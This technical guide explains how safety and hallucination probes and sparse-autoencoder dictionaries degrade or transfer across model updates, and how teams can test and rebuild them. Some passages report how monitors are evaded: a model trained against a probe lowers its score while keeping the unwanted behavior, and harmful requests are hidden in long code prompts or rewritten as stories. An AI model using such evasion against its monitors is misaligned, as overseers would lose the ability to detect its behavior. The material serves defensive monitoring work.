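The predictor probably isn't worth the effort for a small team. Testing four probes on one layer takes only one run of each test set through the updated model, so it makes sense to test them all. A larger operation could start with a short list based on the tables above, putting fine-tuning ahead of quantization and personal-data probes ahead of refusal probes.

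### Larger updates

This benchmark has a single author and used models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. It tested adapters, which involve far less training than developers do between releases. The evidence is mixed on whether heavier training breaks more probes.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested much larger changes and found almost no loss. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of each model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 examples, many of them long chains of reasoning written by a stronger model. On the main test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

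The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, so the probes survived a real change in the activations. This is less surprising given the geometry. If the direction turns by an angle θ, a probe fixed on the old direction still picks up a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is 0.82 at 35°. In the reasoning models the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than this calculation predicts. The size of the turn did not predict the change in accuracy, so measuring the angle can't replace the test.

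The choice of property may explain part of the disagreement with Duan. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan used the same prompts for the refusal probes, which held up best of the four kinds. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan used only the final one. Nobody has yet tested a personal-data probe on DeepSeek's reasoning models, and doing so would better show whether larger updates are really so harmless.

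*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the opposite result in much smaller models. When the models were trained further after probes had been fitted to them, the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps (weight updates). Again the information was still there, and a map fitted to about 7,000 unlabeled pairs restored full performance in every case. A rotation alone recovered only about half, so a team that gets poor results from a Procrustes map could try a less restricted one. The models had at most 160 million parameters, and a model early in its training changes faster than a finished one. The result matters most to a developer that wants to monitor a model during training, because it would have to recalibrate its probes repeatedly as the model changed.

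Dingeto also found cases in which the signal itself was lost. One experiment added a training goal that made certain words easy to read from a model's activations, and fresh probes detected those words with an AUROC above 0.98. After 2,000 steps of ordinary training without that goal, fresh probes reached only about 0.80, close to their score on a model that had never been trained with it. No map can repair a probe in that situation, so step 5 of the procedure is to train a new probe before spending time on realignment.

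Using a frozen probe's score as a training target also makes the probe unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model can learn to lower the score while keeping the unwanted behavior, though a newly trained probe can still detect the property afterward.

None of these experiments covers a new generation with a different architecture, for which a team would normally have to build a new probe.

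### Failures that have nothing to do with the update

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same but people start sending it different text. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts, then tested them on very long prompts that hid harmful requests among code from public repositories. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 10% of the attacks in short prompts and 88% of those in long ones. The simplest design, which averages over all tokens, missed 14% and 99%.

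Averaging fails here because a long prompt dilutes the high scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score zero. The average is 5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but 0.001 in a prompt of 500,000 tokens, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways to make a probe miss fewer long attacks. Training on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3% but was 22 times as expensive. The other way was to change the probe so that it averages over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest average. This version missed 3.0% of the long attacks after training only on short prompts. The second option looks much better for a team that expects to retrain after every update, because the first repeats the extra expense each time.

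Neither fix covers every new kind of input. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that a Gemini model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, compared with 9% of the plain versions.

This research helped Google put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. But all the probes in the Gemini experiments were for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper reports no results from using them on a later version or retraining them for it. The paper provides good evidence about changing inputs, but none about how long a production probe lasts.

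The two kinds of failure need different repairs, so a team has to tell them apart. Suppose a probe caught 90% of attacks in January but catches only 60% in June, after a model update. The team can run January's test prompts through June's model. If the probe still catches 90% of them, the update did no harm and the attacks have changed, so the team needs new training examples rather than realignment. If it catches only 60%, the probe no longer fits the updated model. A result in between suggests both causes. If the old model is still available, running June's attacks through it shows how much of the loss comes from the new inputs.

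A probe can pass the update test and still be a poor detector. The probes that Tsatsos successfully carried over flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos also trained a simple classifier on the prompt text alone. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but on the separate prompts the advantage shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model. A planner should ask for this comparison before funding any probe, because a text-only classifier isn't affected when the guarded model changes.

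## Rebuild a probe on a different model from labeled data

A team with labeled examples can quickly fit a new probe for the next generation of a model. Labeling is slow, and how much of it the team must repeat depends on what it stored and what its labels describe.

### Store the text as well as the activations

Activations saved from one model are no use for training a probe on another, even when the two models have the same shape. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, so a probe made for one runs on the other without raising an error. Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm moved probes between these two models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Their trivia probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on the models they were trained on, but 0.480 after the move. Probes for unsafe responses averaged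 0.497 after the move.

Probes trained on Llama to pick out correct answers to science questions scored 0.196 on Mistral, an odd result that the averages obscure. They ranked most pairs backwards. Reversing their output would have raised the score to 0.804, but a team without labels for the new model couldn't know to do that. The transferred probes did better in a side experiment where the model first had to judge the safety of its own response, but they still averaged only 0.639.

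*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with detectors of false answers. Across five pairs of models, detectors trained on one model's raw activations scored 0.47 to 0.52 on the other's. Nothing in training makes a given entry of the activation vector mean the same thing in two models.

Labeled text avoids this problem, and it is also far smaller. Take a hypothetical model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per layer, and a team with 1,000 labeled examples of 500 tokens each. At 2 bytes per number, the activations take

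$$1{,}000 \times 500 \times 48 \times 5{,}120 \times 2 \approx 246 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or 246 GB. The text takes about 2 MB, at four characters per token. There are several choices in between.

| What the team keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations for every token at every layer | 246 GB |
| Activations for every token at one layer | 5.1 GB |
| One averaged vector per layer for each example | 492 MB |
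| One token at one layer for each example | 10 MB |
| The text | 2 MB |

Storing more tokens per response may improve detection only slightly. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tested a detector called ACT-ViT with 20 and 100 stored tokens per response. On one model, storing 100 tokens took about five times the space and raised AUROC by about 0.003 on one set of questions and 0.012 on another.

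Realignment after a minor update needs only a file of old activations, about 31 MB for 3,000 prompts at one token and one layer.

The team should also store the exact prompt format, the model that wrote each response, the length limit and the labeling instructions. When Bakker and Louizos removed the instructions from their trivia prompts without changing the model, ordinary probes for the correct answer lost 0.111 AUROC on average. That is a larger drop than many of the model updates caused in Duan's benchmark. An early pilot of their safety experiment also gave weak results, probably because a short length limit cut off many responses and the labels described unfinished text.

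### How labeled text ages

Some labels describe a text, regardless of who wrote it. "How do I get into my neighbor's router?" is a request for help with a break-in whichever model receives it. Other labels describe what one model did, such as answering question 12 wrongly. If a newer model answers question 12 correctly, the old label is false for that model.

A team can collect and label new responses, but the newer model may produce too few bad ones. Bakker and Louizos took prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat collections, favoring those that had drawn unsafe responses from a screening model. They then used Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, to label each model's responses.

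| Model | Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 10.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0% | 9.0% |

The last three are the newer models. To collect 100 unsafe responses, a team needs about 820 prompts at Mistral's BeaverTails rate and 10,000 at OLMo's. One of the three OLMo test sets contained no unsafe responses, so its AUROC was undefined.

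Qwen2.5 3B, one of the older models, also gave few unsafe responses to BeaverTails, so age isn't the whole explanation. On Toxic-chat, which comes from real conversations, the newer models gave unsafe responses about as often as the older ones. A team that finds too few unsafe responses should try different prompts before giving up on new labels.

Probes that predict mistakes have the same difficulty. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was correct about 43% of the time and Qwen3 4B about 85%. On easier school problems, the four models in the experiment averaged about 91%, which leaves few wrong solutions to train a probe on.

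### Train on responses from another source

A team can also run the old questions and responses through the new model, as if the new model had written the responses, and train a probe on the resulting activations. This works only if the labels are still true. A made-up product name is made up whichever model wrote it, but the label "the model was guessing" may be true only of the model that wrote the answer.

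The best evidence for this approach comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which describes probes that detect invented names and other entities. The researchers used web searches to label which entities in a response were real. Labeling was expensive, but labeled responses from one model could be used to train effective detectors on others, and the researchers released their datasets for other teams to reuse.

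Even so, reading someone else's mistake is different from making one. The new model may recognize errors it would never write and miss the kind it does write, so the probe needs a test on responses that the new model wrote itself.

Manufactured examples look less promising. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) trained error classifiers on 50 clean examples and 131 with artificial errors, all adapted from existing data instead of labeled model responses. These classifiers did significantly worse than those trained with real model responses, and often worse than simple methods that needed no training data. This was one small experiment on older models, but it suggests a compromise in which the new model writes the responses and the team inserts errors into some of them.

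### Describe each example by its angles to fixed examples

Bakker and Louizos wanted a probe that could move to a new model without new labels. Their method uses *relative representations*, which describe a text by its position relative to other texts.

1. Choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They used 300 for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety.
2. Run the anchors through each model and store the activations. The anchors need no labels.
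3. For any other text, compute the angle between its activation and each anchor's activation in the same model.
4. Train a probe on these angles in one model, then apply it unchanged to the angles from another model.

Let $g^{(m)}(x)$ be the activations of text $x$ at every layer of model $m$, joined into one long vector. The angle to anchor $a_i$ is

$$\theta_i^{(m)}(x) = \arccos \frac{g^{(m)}(x) \cdot g^{(m)}(a_i)}{\lVert g^{(m)}(x)\rVert \, \lVert g^{(m)}(a_i)\rVert}$$

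and with $k$ anchors the probe reads the list $(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k)$. Every model produces $k$ numbers, whatever its size. Joining the layers also means that nobody has to work out which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other. To monitor a whole response, the team computes the angles for each token and averages them.

Suppose model A has activations with two entries, model B has activations with three, and there are three anchors.

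| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | Angles to anchors 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, −3) | 0°, 90°, 180° |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | 90°, 0°, 90° |
| Anchor 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 180°, 90°, 0° |
| Harmful prompt | (1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | 45°, 45°, 135° |
| Harmless prompt | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 135°, 45°, 45° |

An ordinary probe on model A could use the first entry as its score, but in model B the first entry is always zero. A probe that subtracts the first angle from the third works in both models, because they arrange the five texts in the same way and differ only in their coordinates. In both, it gives the harmful prompt 90 and the harmless prompt −90.

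The angles between anchors are only roughly the same across real models. Bakker and Louizos measured the similarity by hiding the identities of the 600 safety anchors and having a program match them across two models using only these angles. The program matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random guessing. Models from the same family were more alike. On Toxic-chat, the program matched 46.8% of anchors within a family and 5.3% across families.

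### How well the probes transferred

In the main tests, Bakker and Louizos treated each model in turn as the new one. They tested each of the other models' probes on the remaining labeled models and transferred the one with the best average. They used no labels from the new model.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC when trained on the new model | AUROC when transferred | Share of advantage over chance kept |
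|---|---|---|---|
| Which trivia answer the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Which trivia answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether a response is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81.1% |
| Whether a response is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 89.6% |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

Both AUROC columns are for probes that read angles. The last column is the ratio of the two AUROCs after subtracting 0.5, the chance level, from each. For BeaverTails, this is (0.864 − 0.5) / (0.949 − 0.5) = 81.1%. The average for the two safety tests is 85.0%.

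The 99.1% is the least useful of these figures, because the probe reads the activations just before the model answers. The mathematics result is more impressive because the probe read only the first 128 tokens of each solution and, after transfer, matched ordinary probes trained on the new model's own labels, which scored 0.779.

The probes also transferred from a small model to a much larger one. A probe trained on Llama 3.2 1B to pick out correct answers had an AUROC of 0.948 on Llama 3.1 70B, against 0.960 for a probe trained on the 70B model itself. A team could therefore develop probes on a small model, at least for this task and within one family, though Bakker and Louizos did not try this with a safety probe. Transfer from the 70B model to the 1B model failed, with an AUROC of 0.505, but even a probe trained on the 1B model itself reached only 0.682.

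How well a safety probe works on other models depends heavily on the model it was trained on. Probes trained on Mistral-7B scored 0.664 on average on other models, while those trained on the other five models averaged between 0.821 and 0.876. A team with labels for only one model can't tell in advance whether its probe will transfer as poorly as Mistral-7B's did. That is a reason to label responses from at least three models, so that each probe can be tested on two others.

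### Where transfer failed

The main tests used a fixed pool of models. Bakker and Louizos then tried models from families outside the pool, and the safety results were much worse.

| New model | BeaverTails, trained on it | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, trained on it | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
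| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

These figures are imprecise. The BeaverTails result for GPT-OSS is based on three unsafe responses per run (1.5% of 200 test prompts). Toxic-chat produced more unsafe responses, but Gemma's result there still varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 0.114. With this much variation, a planner can't rely on the method without first testing it on the model in question.

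Transfer failed most clearly in mathematics. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 0.524, barely better than guessing, while a fresh probe scored 0.787, so the signal was still present in the model. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of its weights for each token. This design may have caused the failure, but trivia probes transferred to the same model very well, scoring 0.944 for correct answers.

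Transfer also tends to fail on models that are bad at the task. Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered only 55.8% of the two-choice questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on that model did well.

Losses are larger at low false-positive rates. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe responses, probes trained on the new model caught 82.0% of unsafe BeaverTails responses, and transferred probes caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%. Bakker and Louizos give no figures for a 1% false-positive rate.

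Scores drop further when the kind of text changes along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 when it was moved to a new model and tested on Toxic-chat. The reverse transfer, from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, scored 0.796.

A team can't yet reliably predict which probe transfers will fail, so for now it has to test them on labeled data. Bakker and Louizos checked whether probes transfer better between models whose anchors are arranged more similarly, and found only weak correlations, between 0.15 and 0.27.

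### Angles after a model update

The same method can make a probe last longer on a single model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, the prompt set Duan and Tsatsos also used, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse unsafe requests. The table gives the average change in AUROC. The anchored probes in this experiment combined six layers.

| Update | Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary probe | Qwen2.5 3B, anchored | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary probe | Qwen2.5 7B, anchored |
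|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.048 | −0.001 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.058 | −0.012 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.081 | −0.003 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.051 | −0.004 |

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the angles, because part of it may come from combining six layers. The comparison includes only ordinary probes that read one layer each. On the 7B model, anchored probes that read one layer did worse than ordinary ones by up to 0.130.

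After updating a model, a team should usually keep the anchor activations from the original model. Recomputing them with the updated model had mixed effects. On the 3B model with 512 examples, it raised the loss from 0.036 to 0.065 for LoRA and from 0.033 to 0.058 for QLoRA. But a team that moves to a different model has to run the anchors through that model.

Realignment can also repair an ordinary probe, so an anchored probe is most attractive when nobody will be available to do the realignment, such as after a team hands over its work and disbands.

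### Other detectors that work on several models

The ACT-ViT probe has one shared network, trained on labeled activations from several models, and a small adapter for each model that converts its activations into a form the network can use. The shared network can be reused on a new model, but training the new model's adapter takes labeled data. *ActMap* (2026) reports that an adapter frozen and reused without any target labels did no better than near chance. A proposal for this kind of detector should therefore budget for labeling examples for each later model.

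*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) avoids the adapter by using attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, each with its own map, and heads in the same position have different functions in different models. For one signal of invented content, the correlation between matching positions in Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B was 0.04. LEMON therefore ignores the order of heads within a layer. It trains on labeled examples from several models, then runs on new ones without further labels. Across 16 models and six datasets, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 0.14 AUROC, and it adds less than 8% overhead to text generation.

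A portable detector should also beat methods that need no training. In a pilot, Deng and colleagues trained a detector on distances between the activations of different tokens. It scored 0.62 to 0.67 on new models, clearly better than raw activations. But without training, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, scored about 0.63, and semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, scored about 0.75. They report that their full method, which combines relations across tokens, layers and parts of the activation vector, outperforms both.

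*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes a detector that uses token identities instead of activations. It detected hallucinations better than the new model's own confidence in 17 of 18 cases when moved between three open models. When the questions changed as well as the model, that advantage disappeared on average.

### Choose a route and check the result

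The choice depends mainly on what the labels describe. If they describe the text, as with harmful prompts, the team should retrain on its old labels. Running several hundred labeled prompts through the new model takes about as much compute as running the several hundred anchors needed to transfer an anchored probe. For trivia questions, the correct answer is the same for every model, so a team could retrain on its old labels and get an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.896 for transfer.

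The choice is harder when the labels describe a model's responses. Labeling the new model's responses is the most reliable option, provided it produces enough bad ones. A classifier such as Llama Guard can do most of the labeling, but the probe will learn its mistakes too, so people need to review a sample. If each label takes a web search or an expert's time, retraining on the old model's labeled responses is more attractive. Bakker and Louizos compared transfer only with training on new labels, so their results don't show whether it beats retraining on old responses. A team with the material for both methods can try each and keep the better probe.

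Transfer makes the most sense when labels are missing or late. A team may have received an anchored probe from an organization that can't share its data, or it may want some protection on release day while labeling continues.

| Route | What it requires | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel and retrain | New responses and new labels | Have people review a sample of the labels, and confirm that the test set has enough bad cases |
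| Retrain on old labels | Stored text with labels that are still true | Test on recent prompts, or on labeled responses that the new model wrote |
| Transfer without labels | An anchored probe and its anchor texts | Test each property separately on labeled examples from the new model, and compare with a method that needs no training |

Every route also needs a new threshold. In *HALMES* (2026), for example, detectors moved between two image-and-text models still had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.86, but they flagged about 34% of normal passages.

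The test set for any of these checks can be much smaller than a training set, but it must contain enough bad cases. With 50 unsafe responses and a true recall of 80%, the measured recall will usually fall between 69% and 91%. Finding 50 takes about 500 responses if 10% are unsafe, and 5,000 if 1% are.

A team that can't label 5,000 responses can start by labeling the 100 that the probe scores highest and another 100 chosen at random. If the top group contains no more unsafe responses than the random one, the probe isn't working on the new model. If it contains more, the probe is worth testing further, but the team can't determine the probe's recall yet because they have labeled few low-scoring responses.

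## Decide whether to train a feature dictionary

A probe finds a property that the team chose in advance. A team that doesn't yet know what to look for can instead train a feature dictionary, which needs no labels and may turn up features that nobody expected. But training a dictionary takes billions of tokens of text for each layer, while a team can refit a probe with several hundred labeled prompts. The dictionary is also still specific to one model.

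### How a sparse autoencoder learns

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how Google DeepMind trained dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models. The first half of the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths from an activation $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second half then rebuilds the activation:

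$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation is a constant plus a few directions multiplied by their strengths. Training adjusts both halves to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second counts the features with a strength above zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use fewer features, but it also makes the copy less accurate.

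Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty is 2 for using the first two directions and 1 for using only the third, so training favors the third.

After training the dictionary, researchers work out what each feature means by reading the text that activates it. One feature in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) responds to idioms, for example to the word "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

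### What training costs

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if versions with different values of $\lambda$ count separately. Google DeepMind used about 15% as much compute to make them as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute that generated some of that model's training targets. It also stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

The storage adds up quickly. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries per activation, and the team stored each entry in 4 bytes. Most dictionaries trained on 8 billion tokens, so one location in one layer needs

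$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 104 tebibytes (TiB). Lieberum and colleagues covered three locations in each of the model's 42 layers, and did the same for the 26 layers of the 2B model.

They still found that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost no more than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once. Storage matters less to a team that knows its settings in advance, because it can train on each activation as the model produces it and then discard it.

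Training a single dictionary is fairly quick. For a dictionary with 131,000 features, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older kind of Google AI processor. Training on eight billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, or around 24 hours, not counting the time to produce the activations. A small team could therefore train a dictionary for one layer, but not the whole suite, which repeats the work for every layer, location, size and value of $\lambda$.

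To produce the second suite, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first, and trained over 1 trillion parameters (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version.

It also includes new kinds of dictionary that read several layers at once, which take especially large amounts of compute to train. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the compute needed for the obvious training method grows with the square of the number of layers. They instead used a method whose compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and started from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers.

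Labeling the features adds to the expense. The first suite has more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap, so a team has to rely on a language model to write most of the labels. Those labels are often poor. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) automatically labeled ordinary dictionaries for four small models and scored how clearly each label identified its feature. Only 4% to 10% of the labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1. A team that promises a million labeled features should therefore state how many of the labels it expects to be reliable.

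### How soon a newer model arrived

| Release | Date |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 |
| Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 | 31 July 2024 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 |
| Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 | 19 December 2025 |
| Paper on Qwen-Scope, Alibaba's suite for its Qwen models | May 2026 |
| Gemma 4, and an outside dictionary for it | by 6 June 2026 |

For someone who always works on the newest Gemma, the first suite, released about a month after its model, was useful for more than seven months, until Gemma 3 replaced that model. The second, released about nine months after its model, was useful for less than six months, until Gemma 4 came out. Google DeepMind built both suites for its own models, so an outside team should expect a longer delay after a model's release.

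Chanin, who is outside Google, produced the Gemma 4 dictionary offered in *Gemma 4 SAEs*. It has 131,000 features and covers a single layer of the 31-billion-parameter model. In late July 2026, Google's own suite was still the one for Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page described its tools as trained on every layer of that family. A single-layer dictionary is much less ambitious than a suite, but this one was available while Gemma 4 was still new.

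Researchers kept using the first suite after Gemma 3 appeared. Google DeepMind credits the suite with enabling safety research on hallucination, secret knowledge in models, and safer training. The studies DeepMind cites for the last two topics date from October and July 2025, respectively, several months after Gemma 3's release. Google's *Gemma Scope* page for developers still offers the first suite for work with Gemma 2.

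### What survives fine-tuning

A team may want to use a base model's dictionary on the chat model fine-tuned from it. Interpretability researchers tried this in 2024 and found it usually worked. On Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, dictionaries from the base model rebuilt the chat model's activations nearly as well as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. The exception was the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed unusually widely. The dictionaries also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker that opens a text, but these were fewer than 1% of tokens.

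The same researchers fixed the problem with extreme activations by training the Mistral dictionary further on 5 million tokens from the chat model. It then performed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million. Each Mistral-7B activation has 4,096 entries, so at 4 bytes per entry, storing one layer's activations takes 82 GB for 5 million tokens, which fits on a laptop, and 13 TB for 800 million.

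Google DeepMind has since used the same approach for every chat dictionary in the second suite. McDougall and colleagues started each one from the matching base dictionary and trained it further on conversations. They took the users' messages from public datasets and had the Gemma models write the responses.

How good a reused dictionary looks depends on how the team measures it. One measure is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt copies miss. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when the copies replace its real activations. Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on the base model to responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with dictionaries trained on its own activations, but the base dictionaries compared less favorably on the share of missed variation. The researchers suggest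 that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next word. A safety team may care about those new features, so it should report both measures.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested the idea more widely, on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries on the base models, then changed the text, and then the model. Switching from web text to chat conversations on the base models increased the variation the dictionaries missed by about 5%. Switching to the chat models added only 2% to 3%. The base-model dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. Most of the loss came from the change in text, so a team should test a reused dictionary on the sort of messages its users send.

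### Check the labels separately

A dictionary can reconstruct an updated model's activations well even if its labels are out of date. Suppose a dictionary has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and someone has labeled the first "questions about tools". A question about picking locks produces the activation (2, 0) in the base model and (0, 2) in the chat model. The dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly, but in the chat model an unrelated feature responds to the question instead of the labeled one.

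Galichin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took the tokens whose activations differed noticeably between the base and chat versions, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens, and compared the features active in each version. The number of features active in both versions, divided by the number active in at least one, was between 0.1 and 0.5. The dictionary allows 100 active features per token, so the two versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

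The difference was larger for refusal. The researchers ranked features in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B separately, by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Only 5 features were in the top 64 for both versions.

The chat model's list also had much more influence on its behavior. The researchers combined each list into a single direction and removed that direction from the chat model's activations while it answered harmful prompts. Removing the direction from its own 64 features reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. When they instead added each direction on harmless prompts, the chat direction made the model refuse about half the time and the base direction less than 5% of the time.

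Prompt formatting may explain part of the mismatch. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, but the base model has no template, so they read its activations at a line break. Refusal is also the only behavior they examined this closely. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust a list of safety features made before the model's safety training.

A team that reuses a dictionary after an update can check it in three steps.

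1. Measure the reconstruction on recent, realistic text, using both measures described above.
2. Retest the labels of the features it relies on.
3. Repeat the search that selected those features.

For the second step, the team can adapt a method that McDougall and colleagues use to score features. They show a language model some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it to describe the feature. They then give a model the description and a shuffled set of passages, and ask which ones activate the feature. To test an old label, the team uses it in place of a new description, with new passages that it has run through the updated model. Suppose half the passages activate the feature, and the old label led to 90% correct answers before the update but only 55% after it. Guessing would get about 50% right, so the label needs rewriting.

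The third step matters because retesting old labels can't reveal newly relevant features. In the refusal experiment, a team that checked only its original 64 features would have missed 59 of the 64 that the chat model used most.

### Reuse a dictionary on a different model

Fine-tuning leaves the architecture unchanged, but a new model generation usually changes it, and the activation vectors may differ in length. Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways to avoid training a new dictionary from scratch. All of them fit something to the new model's activations. The anchor-based probes described earlier need no such fitting, only the new model's activations on the anchor texts.

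The simplest way to carry a dictionary over to a new model is stitching, which uses a linear map like the one for realigning a probe. In 2025, researchers fitted a map between the activations of a smaller and a larger language model and used it to convert the small model's dictionary into a starting point for training the large model's. This reduced the compute needed for that training by up to 50%. The saving is useful, but the team still has to train a dictionary for every new model and check every label.

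*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects several models to one shared space. Each model gets two adapters, one to convert its activations into vectors of 3,072 numbers and one to convert them back. The researchers trained the adapters on four models' activations for matching pieces of text, so that the same text gives a similar vector whichever model reads it. They then trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on the shared vectors.

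A model added later needs only its own pair of adapters, which can be trained without labels. Kim and colleagues added OLMo-2-7B this way and found that 10,000 pieces of matching text worked about as well as 100,000. The dictionary allowed 32 active features per text, and any two of the five models shared about 24 of them. Pairs that included OLMo shared as many as the other pairs, although the dictionary had not been trained on OLMo.

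Despite this agreement, the method has two weaknesses. First, when OLMo was added, the adapters preserved only 73% of the variation in its activations, compared with 97% to 98% for each of the other models in the same test. The researchers suggest that OLMo's vectors, with 4,096 entries, are too long for the shared space, which would be a problem for larger models too. Second, the researchers screened out incompatible models beforehand. The screen fits a simple map from a candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and tests how often a program can pick the matching text out of 4,096. The models they kept all scored at least 90%, and the rest scored 5% or less. A team should run this screen before planning to use the method, because the method may not work at all on a model that fails.

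The researchers tested the dictionary on models with 1.7 to 7.3 billion parameters. They added ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, to the shared space, but they report only how well the texts matched for those models and don't report the dictionary's performance on them.

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that the labels could be shared as well. The method has one numbered list of features, but each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, each text goes through four models, and their combined scores determine which features activate. The method first puts the scores on a common scale so that no model dominates. Half the time, only one randomly chosen model's scores are used, which trains the system to work later with only that model running.

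The four models had about a billion parameters each and came from different families. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in their activations as four separate dictionaries did. The researchers then froze the feature list and attached further models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each.

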